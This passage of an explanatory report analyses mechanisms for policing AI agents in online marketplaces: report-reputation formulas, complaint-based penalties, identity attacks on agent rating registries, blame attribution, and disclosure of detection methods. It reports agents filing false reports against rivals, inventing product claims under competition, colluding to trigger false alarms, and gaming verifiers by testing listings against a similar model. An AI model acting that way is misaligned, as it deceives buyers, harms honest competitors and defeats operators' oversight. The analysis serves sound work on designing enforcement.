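The researchers measured how quickly each mechanism removed violators and compliant agents, and combined the two rates into one score. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better.

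| Environment | Misaligned agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Trained on unrelated bad material | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given hints to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
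| Chatbot | Trained on unrelated bad material | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot | Told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Given hints to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Trained on unrelated bad material | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
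| Fishing | Given hints to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire won five settings to EscRepVote's four, but in all five the misaligned agents had hints or orders to misuse reports. Such agents file many false reports, so removing false reporters works well against them. But with the specially trained agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire scored 0.72, which was worse than chance and the lowest result in the table. It removed well-behaved agents for their own honest mistakes and for the verifier's mistakes. EscRepVote is therefore the safer choice for an operator that does not know what kind of agents it will face.

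Small differences between the scores mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs in the first marketing setting, but 3.40 in a separate test with four runs in the same setting.

The score also counts an agent as a violator whether it broke a norm once in 15 rounds or in every round, so a mechanism can score well by permanently removing agents for a single lapse. Ye and Steinhardt suggest milder penalties for future work, such as temporary suspension or showing an agent's posts to fewer users.

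### How an honest reporter loses its voice

Both reputation mechanisms use a formula of the same form:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed. Because of the 2 and the 3, a newcomer starts at 2/3, or 0.67, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. If the verifier has rejected f of the agent's reports, the penalty is f in RepVote and 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f) in EscRepVote. Ye and Steinhardt also analyse an intermediate version with a fixed penalty of 3 per rejected report, or 3f in total.

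An agent with 10 valid and 10 false reports has a penalty of 10 in RepVote, 30 in the intermediate version and 165 in EscRepVote. The table shows its reputation under each formula. It also shows how many of an agent's 1,000 reports could be false without its reputation falling below 0.67, the level at which a single report triggers a check.

| Formula | Reputation after 10 valid and 10 false reports | False reports possible among 1,000 | Long-run reputation if 10% of reports are false |
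|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 0.52 | 333 | 0.90 |
| Fixed triple penalty | 0.28 | 142 | 0.75 |
| EscRepVote | 0.07 | 17 | 0 |

EscRepVote escalates the penalty to stop agents from using credit earned with true reports to offset false ones. Under RepVote, a dishonest seller could use one report in three to attack a rival indefinitely. EscRepVote prevents this because the credit from true reports grows in proportion to their number, while the penalty grows with roughly the square of the number of false ones.

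The same arithmetic also lowers the reputations of honest reporters who are sometimes wrong. If the verifier rejects 10% of an agent's reports, the agent's reputation is 0.60 after 30 reports, too low for its report alone to trigger a check. Its reputation falls to about 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, at which point it would take 12 reports from such agents to trigger one check. Even an agent that is wrong 1% of the time drops below 0.67 by its 3,300th report. The agents that do the most monitoring therefore lose their influence, even if their accuracy never changes.

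A rejected report may also have been true. If the verifier misses 10% of real violations, a reporter that is always right will still have about 10% of its reports rejected, and will lose reputation as if those reports were false. A verifier that favours agents running on its own language model would damage the reputation of anyone who reported those agents.

The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because they lasted only 15 rounds, probably too few for honest agents to accumulate many errors. The agents also did not learn whose reports the verifier had checked. The results therefore show how well each mechanism filters out false reports, but not whether losing reputation discourages an agent from filing them.

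### Forgiving old mistakes

The operator could ignore old reports, but a window short enough to protect an agent that is sometimes wrong would also let a dishonest agent file more false reports. If only the last 100 reports counted, the agent that is wrong 10% of the time would still be at 0.36. Counting only the last 20, of which two would be false, would keep it at 0.67. A dishonest agent could then also file two false reports in every 20, or 100 in every 1,000 instead of 17.

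Forgiveness also leaves a reputation system open to a known attack, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls oscillation. An actor builds a reputation and then exploits it, possibly repeatedly.

No formula based only on these counts can solve the problem, because an honest agent and a liar may have identical counts. However, an honest agent's mistaken reports should fall on all kinds of sellers, while a liar will probably report mostly close competitors. An operator could therefore require more evidence for a report against a direct rival. Ye and Steinhardt propose exploring this, and also suggest requiring agents to review another agent chosen at random. Agents could then no longer choose their victims, but they could still lie when assigned a rival.

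Another approach is to expect a certain number of mistakes and penalise only the excess.

### Ignoring the expected number of false complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, apply this approach to buyers' complaints. Their mechanism, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation without checking whether any particular claim is true. The penalty each round is

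c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the tolerated share, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity. The tolerance is slightly higher than the expected level of mistaken complaints. In the main simulations, that level was 5% and the tolerance about 7.5%. A seller with complaints from 6% of buyers would pay nothing, while one with 10% would pay for the 2.5 points above the tolerance.

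The factor (1 + λr) makes the penalty for the same excess about 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

The researchers simulated markets with 30 merchants whose agents wrote product listings over five rounds. They ran 30 versions of the market with each of four language models. The table shows the share of normal sales that an honest seller kept.

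| Penalty | Sales kept by honest sellers |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Three established reputation or detection methods | 96% each |
| Flat penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| CARP without the tolerance | 89% |

One of the three established methods uses the same type of formula as RepVote. CARP had the lowest combined harm to buyers and honest sellers with each of the four models.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what dishonest agents wrote. It protected buyers by reducing those agents' sales. The agents became much more honest only when the researchers' code added a note after each fall in reputation, asking the agent to reconsider what might have lowered its reputation and sales. When agents received this note and kept a lasting memory of it, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other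 two. A general note that mentioned neither reputation nor penalties had almost no effect, even with the penalty in place.

This bears on the collusion experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which fines and notices always came together. It suggests a penalty may need an explanation to change an agent's behavior. An operator usually cannot add text to the instructions of someone else's agent, but it can send a notice with each penalty.

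The experiment also provides some evidence about forgiveness. Agents without the lasting memory stopped lying when their reputation fell and started again once it recovered. An operator that restores an agent's reputation could keep a record of past penalties and remind the agent of them.

### When the expected level is wrong

CARP needs an estimate of how often satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues base it on the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market. Their own results cast doubt on this assumption, because models told to be honest still invented 63% to 80% of the claims they added when under competitive pressure. They advise using sellers with even fewer complaints when liars are common, but an operator would have to know how common liars are to follow this advice.

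Misjudging the level in either direction does harm. If the true level is 5% and the operator assumes 20%, the tolerance rises to 30% and many liars go unpunished. If the operator assumes 2%, the tolerance is 3% and honest sellers lose reputation round after round.

CARP also uses the same tolerance level for every seller. Suppose 9% of an honest shoe seller's customers complain because the shoes don't fit, while 2% of charger buyers complain by mistake. With a tolerance of 7.5%, the shoe seller incurs a penalty every round, and a dishonest charger seller can mislead some buyers without penalty. Separate levels for shoes and chargers would help, but a product category in which most sellers lied would get a high tolerance. To avoid this, the operator could have people test a random sample of products in each category.

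Even when the tolerance is set correctly, small sellers are more likely to exceed it by chance. An honest seller with 20 sales in a round can expect one mistaken complaint, but a second would raise the complaint rate to 10%, above the tolerance. If each buyer has an independent 5% chance of complaining, the seller would exceed the tolerance in about 26% of rounds, compared with fewer than 0.1% for a seller with 1,000 sales. A fair version would require stronger evidence of an excess when a seller has few sales.

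Buyers must also be able to recognise a false claim. Yang and colleagues calculated how much harm a seller could do if it planned perfectly and kept complaints against it at the tolerated level. It would mislead 2.3% of buyers in the standard case, 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints rose to 20%. These figures assume that the operator knows the complaint rates and adjusts the tolerated level to match. CARP fails when misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. This could easily happen with a charger that never passed its advertised safety test, because most buyers would notice nothing wrong.

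The simulations included mistaken complaints but no malicious ones from rivals. For a seller with 1,000 sales and 50 mistaken complaints, about 30 malicious ones would be enough to trigger a penalty. If only buyers could complain, a rival would have to make about 30 purchases, which would be expensive if the seller sold luxury watches but would total only about 30 cents for a one-cent service.

### Agents that change their names

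Reputation matters little if an agent can easily replace its identity. In the earlier example, a 14-day suspension cost the seller's owner $2,800, or $200 a day. If the owner could open a new account for $10 and win back the customers within three days, the suspension would cost only about $610.

Reporters can escape their records in the same way. Under EscRepVote, one false report cuts a newcomer's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, but the reporter can restore it by opening a new account. An attacker with 20 accounts could file one false report against each of 20 honest rivals, and every report would trigger a check. If the verifier had a false positive rate of 5% and its errors were independent, it would have a 64% chance of removing at least one rival. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations did not include this attack, because removed agents could not return and no agent could open extra accounts.

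Evidence from real systems suggests that such attacks would be cheap. ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering AI agents and posting ratings of them on blockchains, shared databases that no single operator controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 ratings on three blockchains, from the launch in January 2026 to May 13. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October. Many of these may not be working agents, since only 3% to 15% of registrations in the data to May, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service.

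The standard prohibits owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by using a new account. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid for or used the agent. A single top rating, which cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to raise the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100.

Destroying a reputation was just as easy. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. Because the standard sets practically no limit on the number a reviewer can enter, a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. One absurd rating would barely change a median, but a large group of fake reviewers could still shift it.

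Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if the same account had provided their first funds. They then removed all ratings from these reviewers.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left without any ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Some flagged reviewers may be independent, for example if they only share a funding source because they got their first funds from the same exchange. But in the largest groups, reviewers also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. The study did not establish that anyone lost money because of manipulated ratings.

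When an operator deletes suspicious ratings, an honest agent that did nothing to obtain them can lose its whole record. This is unfair to the agent, so the operator should mark it as unrated rather than give it a low score.

### What identity requirements would cost newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why honest newcomers suffer when identities are easy to replace. In its model, two players who cooperate earn 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If everyone trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, change names and cheat again, earning 2 points every round.

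Established players can deter others from cheating and then changing names by exploiting newcomers, who have to accept this for a while to earn trust. A cheat who changes names then gains 1 extra point by cheating but loses 2 in the next round, by receiving −1 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as players can easily take on new identities.

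In a reporting system, the operator could give newcomers a starting score of 0.33 instead of 0.67, so that two of them would have to report a claim to trigger a check. An attacker would then need twice as many accounts, but an honest newcomer that noticed a false claim could no longer trigger a check by itself.

Ratings based on payments have a similar drawback for new providers. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a provider for each buyer by tracing payments from providers the buyer already uses, through their other customers, to the provider being rated. Fake accounts that pay only one another do not affect the rating. Using 66 million real payments, the researchers estimated that manipulating the ratings would cost attackers 20% of what the targeted buyers spend, compared with 0.9% for a standard method based on shared customers. However, a new provider has no rating for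 a buyer until it gains a customer connected to providers that buyer already uses. *AgentValve* limits how much buyers can lose to fake providers, but a new provider has to pay for its first connection to the network.

Deposits exclude newcomers with little money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either serve its customers or take their money and start again under another name. Suppose an agent with $1,000 of orders could earn $50 by delivering or steal $500, and a new identity costs $10. Ignoring future income, it gains $440 more by stealing, so the operator would have to require a deposit of about $440 to deter it. A good reputation gives the agent more future income to lose, but it also attracts more orders and so more money to steal. The deposit also ties up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere.

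Even a small registration fee can be too high for agents that earn very little. Among the agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could measure, the typical one had received $0.70. A $1 fee would exceed the total income of more than half of them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified owner, which the operator can do instead of charging a fee. One owner could still run 20 agents, but the system would treat their reports as coming from a single source. If the operator suspended an agent, its owner could not simply register another.

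The best evidence on the drawbacks of identity requirements concerns people. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis (websites that volunteers write together) that began requiring contributors to log in. Low-quality contributions fell sharply, but most of the contributions lost were of higher quality. Even people who already had accounts contributed less. The effect is probably smaller in a marketplace, because a seller that expects to earn money will put up with more inconvenience than a volunteer. It could still be large for owners who lack the required documents or run an agent only occasionally.

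Owners can be verified without making their names public. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, with a separate organisation checking that nobody receives two. Rivals and buyers could then see an owner's whole record in the marketplace. This scheme seems the best option for a marketplace that pays its sellers, because the marketplace probably has their bank details already. For services that earn a few cents, limiting newcomers to small transactions would exclude fewer honest owners than verification or a deposit.

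Mistakes also become more serious when owners cannot replace their identities. At present, an honest owner can escape a wrongful suspension or a campaign of false reports by opening a new account. If that is no longer possible, a single error can exclude the owner and all of its agents, so the operator needs to make more accurate decisions and provide a prompt way to appeal.

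## Sharing blame and its costs

Once the operator has verified who owns each agent, it knows whom to charge for that agent's conduct. When several agents contribute to one harm, it must also decide how much blame each bears. Suppose someone buys a "waterproof" watch that leaks. The seller's agent made the false claim in its listing. The manufacturer's agent independently made the same claim in a product notice, which a comparison site copied and a newsletter repeated. The buyer saw both claims, and either would have led to the sale. The accountability layer must give each agent a responsibility score, because the penalty in Alqithami's framework is proportional to that score.

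### Two formulas for a responsibility score

Alqithami gives two formulas and uses the same symbol for both. One is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Imagine that the agents become active one at a time. In any given order, the agent whose arrival makes the harm happen takes all the blame. An agent's score is the share of all possible orders in which it is that agent:

ρᵢ(e) = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [φ(e, S ∪ {i}) − φ(e, S)]

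N is the number of agents, and the sum runs over every group S that excludes agent i. φ(e, S) is 1 if the harm e would still have occurred with only the agents in S active, and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the agents in S come before agent i. In the watch example there are two arrival orders, and whichever agent arrives first is enough to cause the sale, so each agent gets 50%.

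The other formula, the path rule, uses the causal links in the event log. Each chain of links from an agent's action to the harm has a weight of 0.8 for one link, 0.8² for two, and so on. An agent's score is the total weight of its chains divided by the total for all agents.

| Agent | Links to the sale | Weight | Path rule | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's | 1 | 0.8 | 61% | 50% |
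| Manufacturer's | 3 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 39% | 50% |

The Shapley value is hard to compute because it requires working out what each group of agents would have caused without the others. With 100 agents there are about 10³⁰ groups. Alqithami proposes sampling at most 32 of them for each event, which is too few to determine 100 separate shares without further assumptions. The path rule requires only the links already in the log.

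The path rule always divides all the blame among the agents linked to the harm. Suppose buyers return watches because a factory fitted faulty seals, and would have done so whatever any agent had written. The Shapley value assigns no blame to any agent, because adding any agent to the group doesn't change the outcome. But if only one seller has a recorded link to the returns, the path rule gives that seller all the blame, however weak the link is.

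### When one agent gave the order

Now suppose the manufacturer's agent orders the seller's agent to call the watch waterproof, which it would not otherwise have done. The order leads to a received message, the message to a listing, and the listing to the sale. The order is again three links from the harm and the listing is one link away, so the path rule still assigns 61% of the blame to the agent that obeyed. The Shapley value still assigns 50% to each agent, because the harm now requires both and whichever is added second in the calculation completes it.

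The path rule is the less fair of the two here. It discounts distant causes, and a good reason to do so is that a longer chain has more links that could be mistaken. That reason is weak if the manufacturer's agent signed its message, because the log then proves that it gave the order. The discount also favours those who give orders over those who carry them out. If the manufacturer's agent gave the same order to two sellers' agents, and the buyer saw both listings, the Shapley value would put 67% of the blame on the manufacturer's agent and 17% on each seller's agent. The path rule would put only 39% on the manufacturer's agent, although no false listing would exist without its order.

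Equal shares may be wrong too. If the manufacturer's agent supplied a forged test certificate, it deceived the seller's agent and deserves most of the blame. If the seller's agent knew the watch leaked, it should have refused. Neither formula has a term for knowledge, authority or the ability to refuse. A responsibility score can at best measure how much an agent contributed to the harm, so the operator has to consider fault separately before it imposes a fine.

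Researchers who study failures in teams of language-model agents have had to make similar choices. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. Here that step is the order, so the manufacturer's agent would take all the blame. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs a language model to leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent, unless their own action also contributed. Posting a false claim probably counts as contributing. *ASCon* (2026) can attribute one failure to several agents, each with its own faulty steps.

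*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes a failure to the checker if the checker was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Under this rule, the blame in the marketplace would fall on the operator's own listing filter rather than on the manufacturer or the seller.

That rule makes sense for repairing a system but not for punishing anyone. Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies that can follow a failure: correcting it, penalising those responsible, compensating those harmed, and preventing it from happening again. The operator should fix the filter to prevent another failure, even if the filter deserves no moral blame. To compensate the buyer, the operator could divide the cost of the refund among the agents according to their contributions.

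### Why no formula is fair in every respect

The Shapley value can also divide a financial loss among agents that were supposed to cooperate. Each agent's share is the amount that would be recovered if it corrected its behaviour, averaged over every order in which the agents could correct theirs. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that this method can assign an agent more blame when its behaviour improves.

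In a hypothetical case, a packing agent and a delivery agent each choose to work in the morning or the evening. They earn $1,000 if both choose the morning, $200 if both choose the evening, and nothing if they choose different times. The packing agent mistakenly chooses the evening.

| | Delivery agent keeps to the morning | Delivery agent switches to the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $200 |
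| Loss compared with the best plan | $1,000 | $800 |
| Packing agent's blame | $900 | $400 |
| Delivery agent's blame | $100 | $400 |

The delivery agent earns the pair $200 by adapting to its partner's mistake, but its blame quadruples. If the delivery agent keeps to the morning, the packing agent could recover the whole $1,000 alone, so the packing agent takes most of the blame. After the switch, neither agent can improve the result alone, so they share the blame for the loss equally. A delivery agent that wanted to minimise its blame would therefore keep to the morning and let the plan fail.

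Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can always satisfy four reasonable requirements:

- it distributes the whole loss
- agents that contribute equally get equal blame
- an agent that makes no difference gets none
- an agent never gets more blame for improving the result while the others' behaviour stays the same.

One proposed compromise, called average participation, would lower the delivery agent's blame in the example from $233 to $133 after the switch, but it would assign only $267 of the $800 loss. That shortfall is reasonable when the scores determine fines, since an operator need not punish someone for every dollar lost. The method is a poor way to divide refunds, because buyers would have to bear the remaining $533.

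Triantafyllou and colleagues also require that, when the software has to estimate how the agents behave, no agent receives more blame merely because the estimate is uncertain. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the principle that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. In their simulations, scores based on a single best estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with any plausible behaviour avoided this but left more of the loss unassigned.

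The path rule fails this test when records go missing. If the log loses the manufacturer's chain in the first watch example, the seller's share rises from 61% to 100%. Alqithami states a theorem that scores settle even if the network loses 20% of records. But in the proof, the software tests each link only once, so it can't find a lost one later. At that loss rate, a chain of three links survives intact only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. An agent at the far end of such a chain would escape blame about half the time, and the agents nearer to the harm would bear its share.

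### Links that rest on prediction

The path rule also depends on the links in the log being causal, but the Granger test that creates them only detects whether one agent's behavior helps predict another's. Suppose a supplier puts a false specification on its website. One seller's agent reads it at eight each morning and another seller's agent reads it at nine, and each updates its listings. The first seller's updates predict the second's, so the test may add a link between them, although the second would have made the same false claims without the first. The first seller could then receive part of the blame for its rival's listings.

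The test can also miss a real cause. If an agent gives the same order every hour, the test has no variation to compare, so the agent's influence may never appear. The log's hashes make influence harder to detect because two almost identical actions have completely different hashes, so the reward is the only number in the record that a prediction could sensibly use.

Operators of language-model agents can often use better evidence. Liao and colleagues link two steps when the later one uses information the earlier one produced, not merely because the steps happened close together in time. In the marketplace, a signed order or a copied specification would support such a link. To use this evidence, the operator has to keep readable messages as well as hashes.

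### The proof about false links

Alqithami tries to keep false links out of the log by making the test stricter over time. At step t, the software adds a link only if the test statistic, F, exceeds a threshold:

hₜ = h₀ + √(2 log t)

According to the theorem, the probability of ever adding a false link is at most e^(−h₀²/2). With h₀ = 4.89, that would be less than one in 100,000.

The proof assumes that a test at step t gives a false result with probability at most e^(−hₜ²/2). It then adds these probabilities over all steps, writing each one as e^(−h₀²/2) × 1/t and treating the sum of 1/t as 1. But the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, reaching about 14.4 after a million steps.

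The error arises when the proof squares the threshold. The full result is

hₜ² = h₀² + 2h₀√(2 log t) + 2 log t

and the proof leaves out the middle term. Restoring it multiplies each probability by a further factor of e^(−h₀√(2 log t)), which shrinks fast enough to keep the sum finite. The corrected sum is at most 1 + 1/h₀², or about 1.04 when h₀ is 4.89, so this mistake hardly changes the answer. The proof also counts only one test per step, whereas 100 agents would require 800. Allowing for that raises the bound to about 0.5%, which is still low.

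The assumed probability for a single test is a much bigger problem. A formula such as e^(−h²/2) suits a statistic that follows the normal distribution, but according to the proof, F follows an F-distribution with 8 and 1 degrees of freedom. With only 1 degree of freedom in the denominator, hardly any data remain for estimating random variation, so F is often very large by chance. It exceeds 4.89 about 34% of the time, or about 12% if it is also divided by eight, as the proof's notation suggests. Reducing the risk in a single test to one in 100,000 would require a threshold of about six billion.

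Longer records would make false results much rarer, and with plenty of data F would exceed 4.89 by chance only about five times in a million. But as the threshold rose, the probability of a false result would still fall more slowly than the proof assumes, and the sum of these probabilities over all time would again grow without limit. The theorem therefore fails as stated, although a system with long records could have few false links in practice.

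An operator can measure how often the test produces false links. It could run the test on pairs of sellers that had no contact and no common source of information, and count the links it finds, all of which would be false.

### How often software blames the right agent

Alqithami reports a top-1 attribution accuracy of 0.97 in the runs with deliberate attackers, meaning that the agent with the highest score was the right one in 97% of cases. In both simulated tasks, a single agent commits each violation, and its own action reveals it. No agent gives orders, and no harm requires two agents. The result is encouraging for finding an obvious culprit, but it does not test whether the software divides blame correctly. The software could also rank the right agent first and still give it far too large or too small a share.

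The task is much harder in records of real teamwork. Liao and colleagues tested their method on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. For each run, experts had identified the responsible agent and the decisive step.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams designed by hand | 58 | 74% | 33% |
| Teams designed by an algorithm | 126 | 67% | 50% |

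An operator who fined agents based on this method would fine the wrong one in about a quarter to a third of cases. Even when the method identifies the right agent, it often identifies the wrong act, so the agent's owner would have to answer a mistaken accusation.

These results came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best current models may do better, but three newer open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o with the same method. The agents in these records were working together and had no reason to hide anything. In a market, an agent could leave misleading records to shift the blame to a competitor.

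### Equal fines and unequal owners

Correct scores can still lead to unfair penalties. Suppose the total fine for a false claim is $1,000 and a seller with a score of 61% pays $610. That is about six days' profit for an owner who makes $100 a day, but only about an hour and a half's profit for one who makes $10,000 a day. The richer owner may treat the fine as an ordinary business cost. Alqithami's framework has the same weakness, because its penalty weight is the same for every agent.

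A fine in proportion to profit would burden sellers more equally. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used such fines in their simulated market, but their $200 minimum would burden the smallest firms most. An operator could base the fine on sales instead, since it knows what each seller sold but not what each one spent. Refunds should not depend on the owner's wealth, because a buyer with a leaking watch has lost the same amount whether the seller is large or small.

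A fixed fine also deters groups less when their members share it. If a single seller gains $150 from a false claim and pays a $1,000 fine, it loses $850. If ten sellers spread the claim together, gain $150 each and split the fine equally, each pays $100 and keeps $50. The total fine therefore has to grow with the total gain, or sellers will have a reason to break rules together.

### Why allocations became less equal

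With 50 agents, Alqithami's framework left allocations slightly less equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient. This is the average difference between two agents' allocations, over all ordered pairs including each agent with itself, divided by twice the average allocation. If two agents receive 40 and 60 units, the average difference is 10 and the average allocation is 50, so the coefficient is 10/100, or 0.1.

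The table gives the index for the resource-sharing task without deliberate attackers.

| Agents | No accountability layer | Full framework | Forced patches only | Reward penalties only | Static guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.206 | 0.161 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.158 | 0.093 |

The framework increased inequality by about 11% with 50 agents and 5% with 100. The small fall in inequality with 10 agents is within the margin of error. An earlier version of the same study reported that the framework lowered the Gini index by 33% in the best case.

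Alqithami had already warned in the 2025 conference paper that higher penalties could make inequality worse. Quadrupling the penalty raised the inequality index in six of eight comparisons. Both exceptions involved 50 agents and a system that redistributed part of the resource.

The patches seem to have caused the rise in inequality, since later results showed that it rose when the software used only patches but not when it used only reward penalties. Violations were common among the 50 agents, and the software probably held back some violators while others kept taking large amounts. Inequality fell under the static guard, which limited every agent.

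Inequality that results from restraining violators is not unfair in itself, because an agent that took more than the rule allowed had no right to the excess. The Gini index does not show whether a distribution is fair, because it stays the same when agents swap shares. For example, it is 0.1 whether a violator receives 60 units and a compliant agent 40, or the violator receives 40 and the compliant agent 60.

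A patched agent has a complaint if others did the same thing and remained free to continue. False or missing links can change which agents the framework selects, so one agent may lose part of its allocation while another that requested just as much does not. The operator should check for this by comparing patched agents with unpatched ones that made similar requests. If it cannot restrain all the violators at once, it could rotate the patches among them so that the same owners do not always bear the loss.

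## What enforcement should disclose, and to whom

A demand for transparency has to specify what the operator should disclose and to whom, because people need different information. An owner who has to pay 61% of a refund can check that share only if the operator discloses the formula and the causal links behind it. A buyer deciding whether to trust a listing needs information such as the share of false claims that the software misses.

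An operator can disclose its norms, its detection method and thresholds, the evidence in a case, the reasons for a sanction, and aggregate results such as error rates. The table lists suggested disclosures by the marketplace to each audience. Auditors here are outsiders with access to confidential records.

| | Agent and owner | Buyers and other third parties | Auditors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
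| Norms | In full, because a seller cannot follow a rule it does not know | In full, so that buyers can recognise a violation | In full, with earlier versions, to check which version applied | In full, so that anyone can criticise a bad rule |
| Detection method and thresholds | What the software checks, so that honest sellers can prepare; exact thresholds only if they would not help a seller cheat | Which claims nobody has tested, so that buyers know when to be careful | Everything, because auditors need to rerun decisions | A general description, so that experts can point out weaknesses |
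| Evidence in a case | All evidence against the agent, because its owner cannot answer evidence it has not seen; no reporters' names, to prevent retaliation | Findings about products they bought, because they may need a refund | Complete files for a random sample, so that the operator cannot choose the cases | None by default, because files contain trade secrets and unproven accusations |
| Reasons for a sanction | The norm, the act and the way back to good standing, so that the owner can correct the problem or challenge the decision | The result of any complaint they made, so that they know whether complaining works | The reasons and the data behind them, to test whether the reasons are the real ones | Anonymous examples, to show how the operator interprets its rules |
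| Aggregate results | Error rates for similar sellers, to reveal unequal treatment | The share of false claims missed, to judge how far to trust listings | The raw data, because the operator could pick flattering figures | Regular totals of penalties and known errors, to allow comparison with other marketplaces |

Leaving out reporters' names makes it harder for an owner to show that a report came from a hostile competitor. The operator can reduce this problem by disclosing whether the reporter sells a competing product. The entry on thresholds is the most disputed, because operators often argue that sellers would use them to cheat.

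### The argument for secrecy

The argument has three premises:

1. Disclosing the detection method helps violators adapt.
2. Their adaptation defeats the norm.
3. Secrecy prevents the adaptation.

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) examines this argument as police forces, tax agencies and lenders use it, and concludes that it applies much less often than they suggest.

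Disclosure helps violators game the software only if the software measures a proxy, something that stands in for what the norm is about. Violators must also be able to change the proxy without much trouble or risk, and without changing the underlying conduct. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, software flags airline passengers who pay cash at the last minute, as drug smugglers often do. A smuggler who knew this could book two weeks ahead with a credit card. But cash leaves fewer traces and smuggling may not allow much planning, so the change might not be worth making.

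Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complex software is hard to game even if the operator lists everything it measures. To change the result, a person would have to alter many features together without knowing how much each one counts. Lenders already disclose the factors in their decisions without giving the exact weights.

This is less reassuring when the seller is an AI agent. An agent can write a thousand versions of a listing overnight and test each one on a language model similar to the operator's verifier. Cofone and Strandburg thought swamping an enforcer with innocent cases that look suspicious would usually take too much effort, but agents can produce such cases easily. Alqithami assumes that some agents will collude to trigger false alarms.

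### Complying and only looking compliant

Violators who adapt to a check undermine the norm only if they learn to pass the check while still breaking the norm. For example, someone who learns that late payments lower a credit score, and starts paying on time to get a loan, has probably become a safer borrower. For each check, the operator can ask whether the easiest way to pass also complies with the norm.

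| What the operator discloses | Cheapest way for a dishonest seller to pass | Does the seller now comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags the word "waterproof" in listings without a certificate number | Write "safe for swimming" instead | No |
| The software accepts any certificate number in the right format | Invent a number | No |
| The software confirms each certificate with the laboratory that issued it | Have the watch tested, and fix it if it fails | Yes |
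| Staff buy and test watches from 10% of sellers each month, chosen at random | Fit a proper seal or drop the claim | Yes |

In the last two rows, publishing the method helps honest sellers and gives dishonest ones nothing to exploit. For the random test, only the list of sellers to be tested in the coming month has to stay secret. A seller that lied all year would have a 72% chance of being tested at least once.

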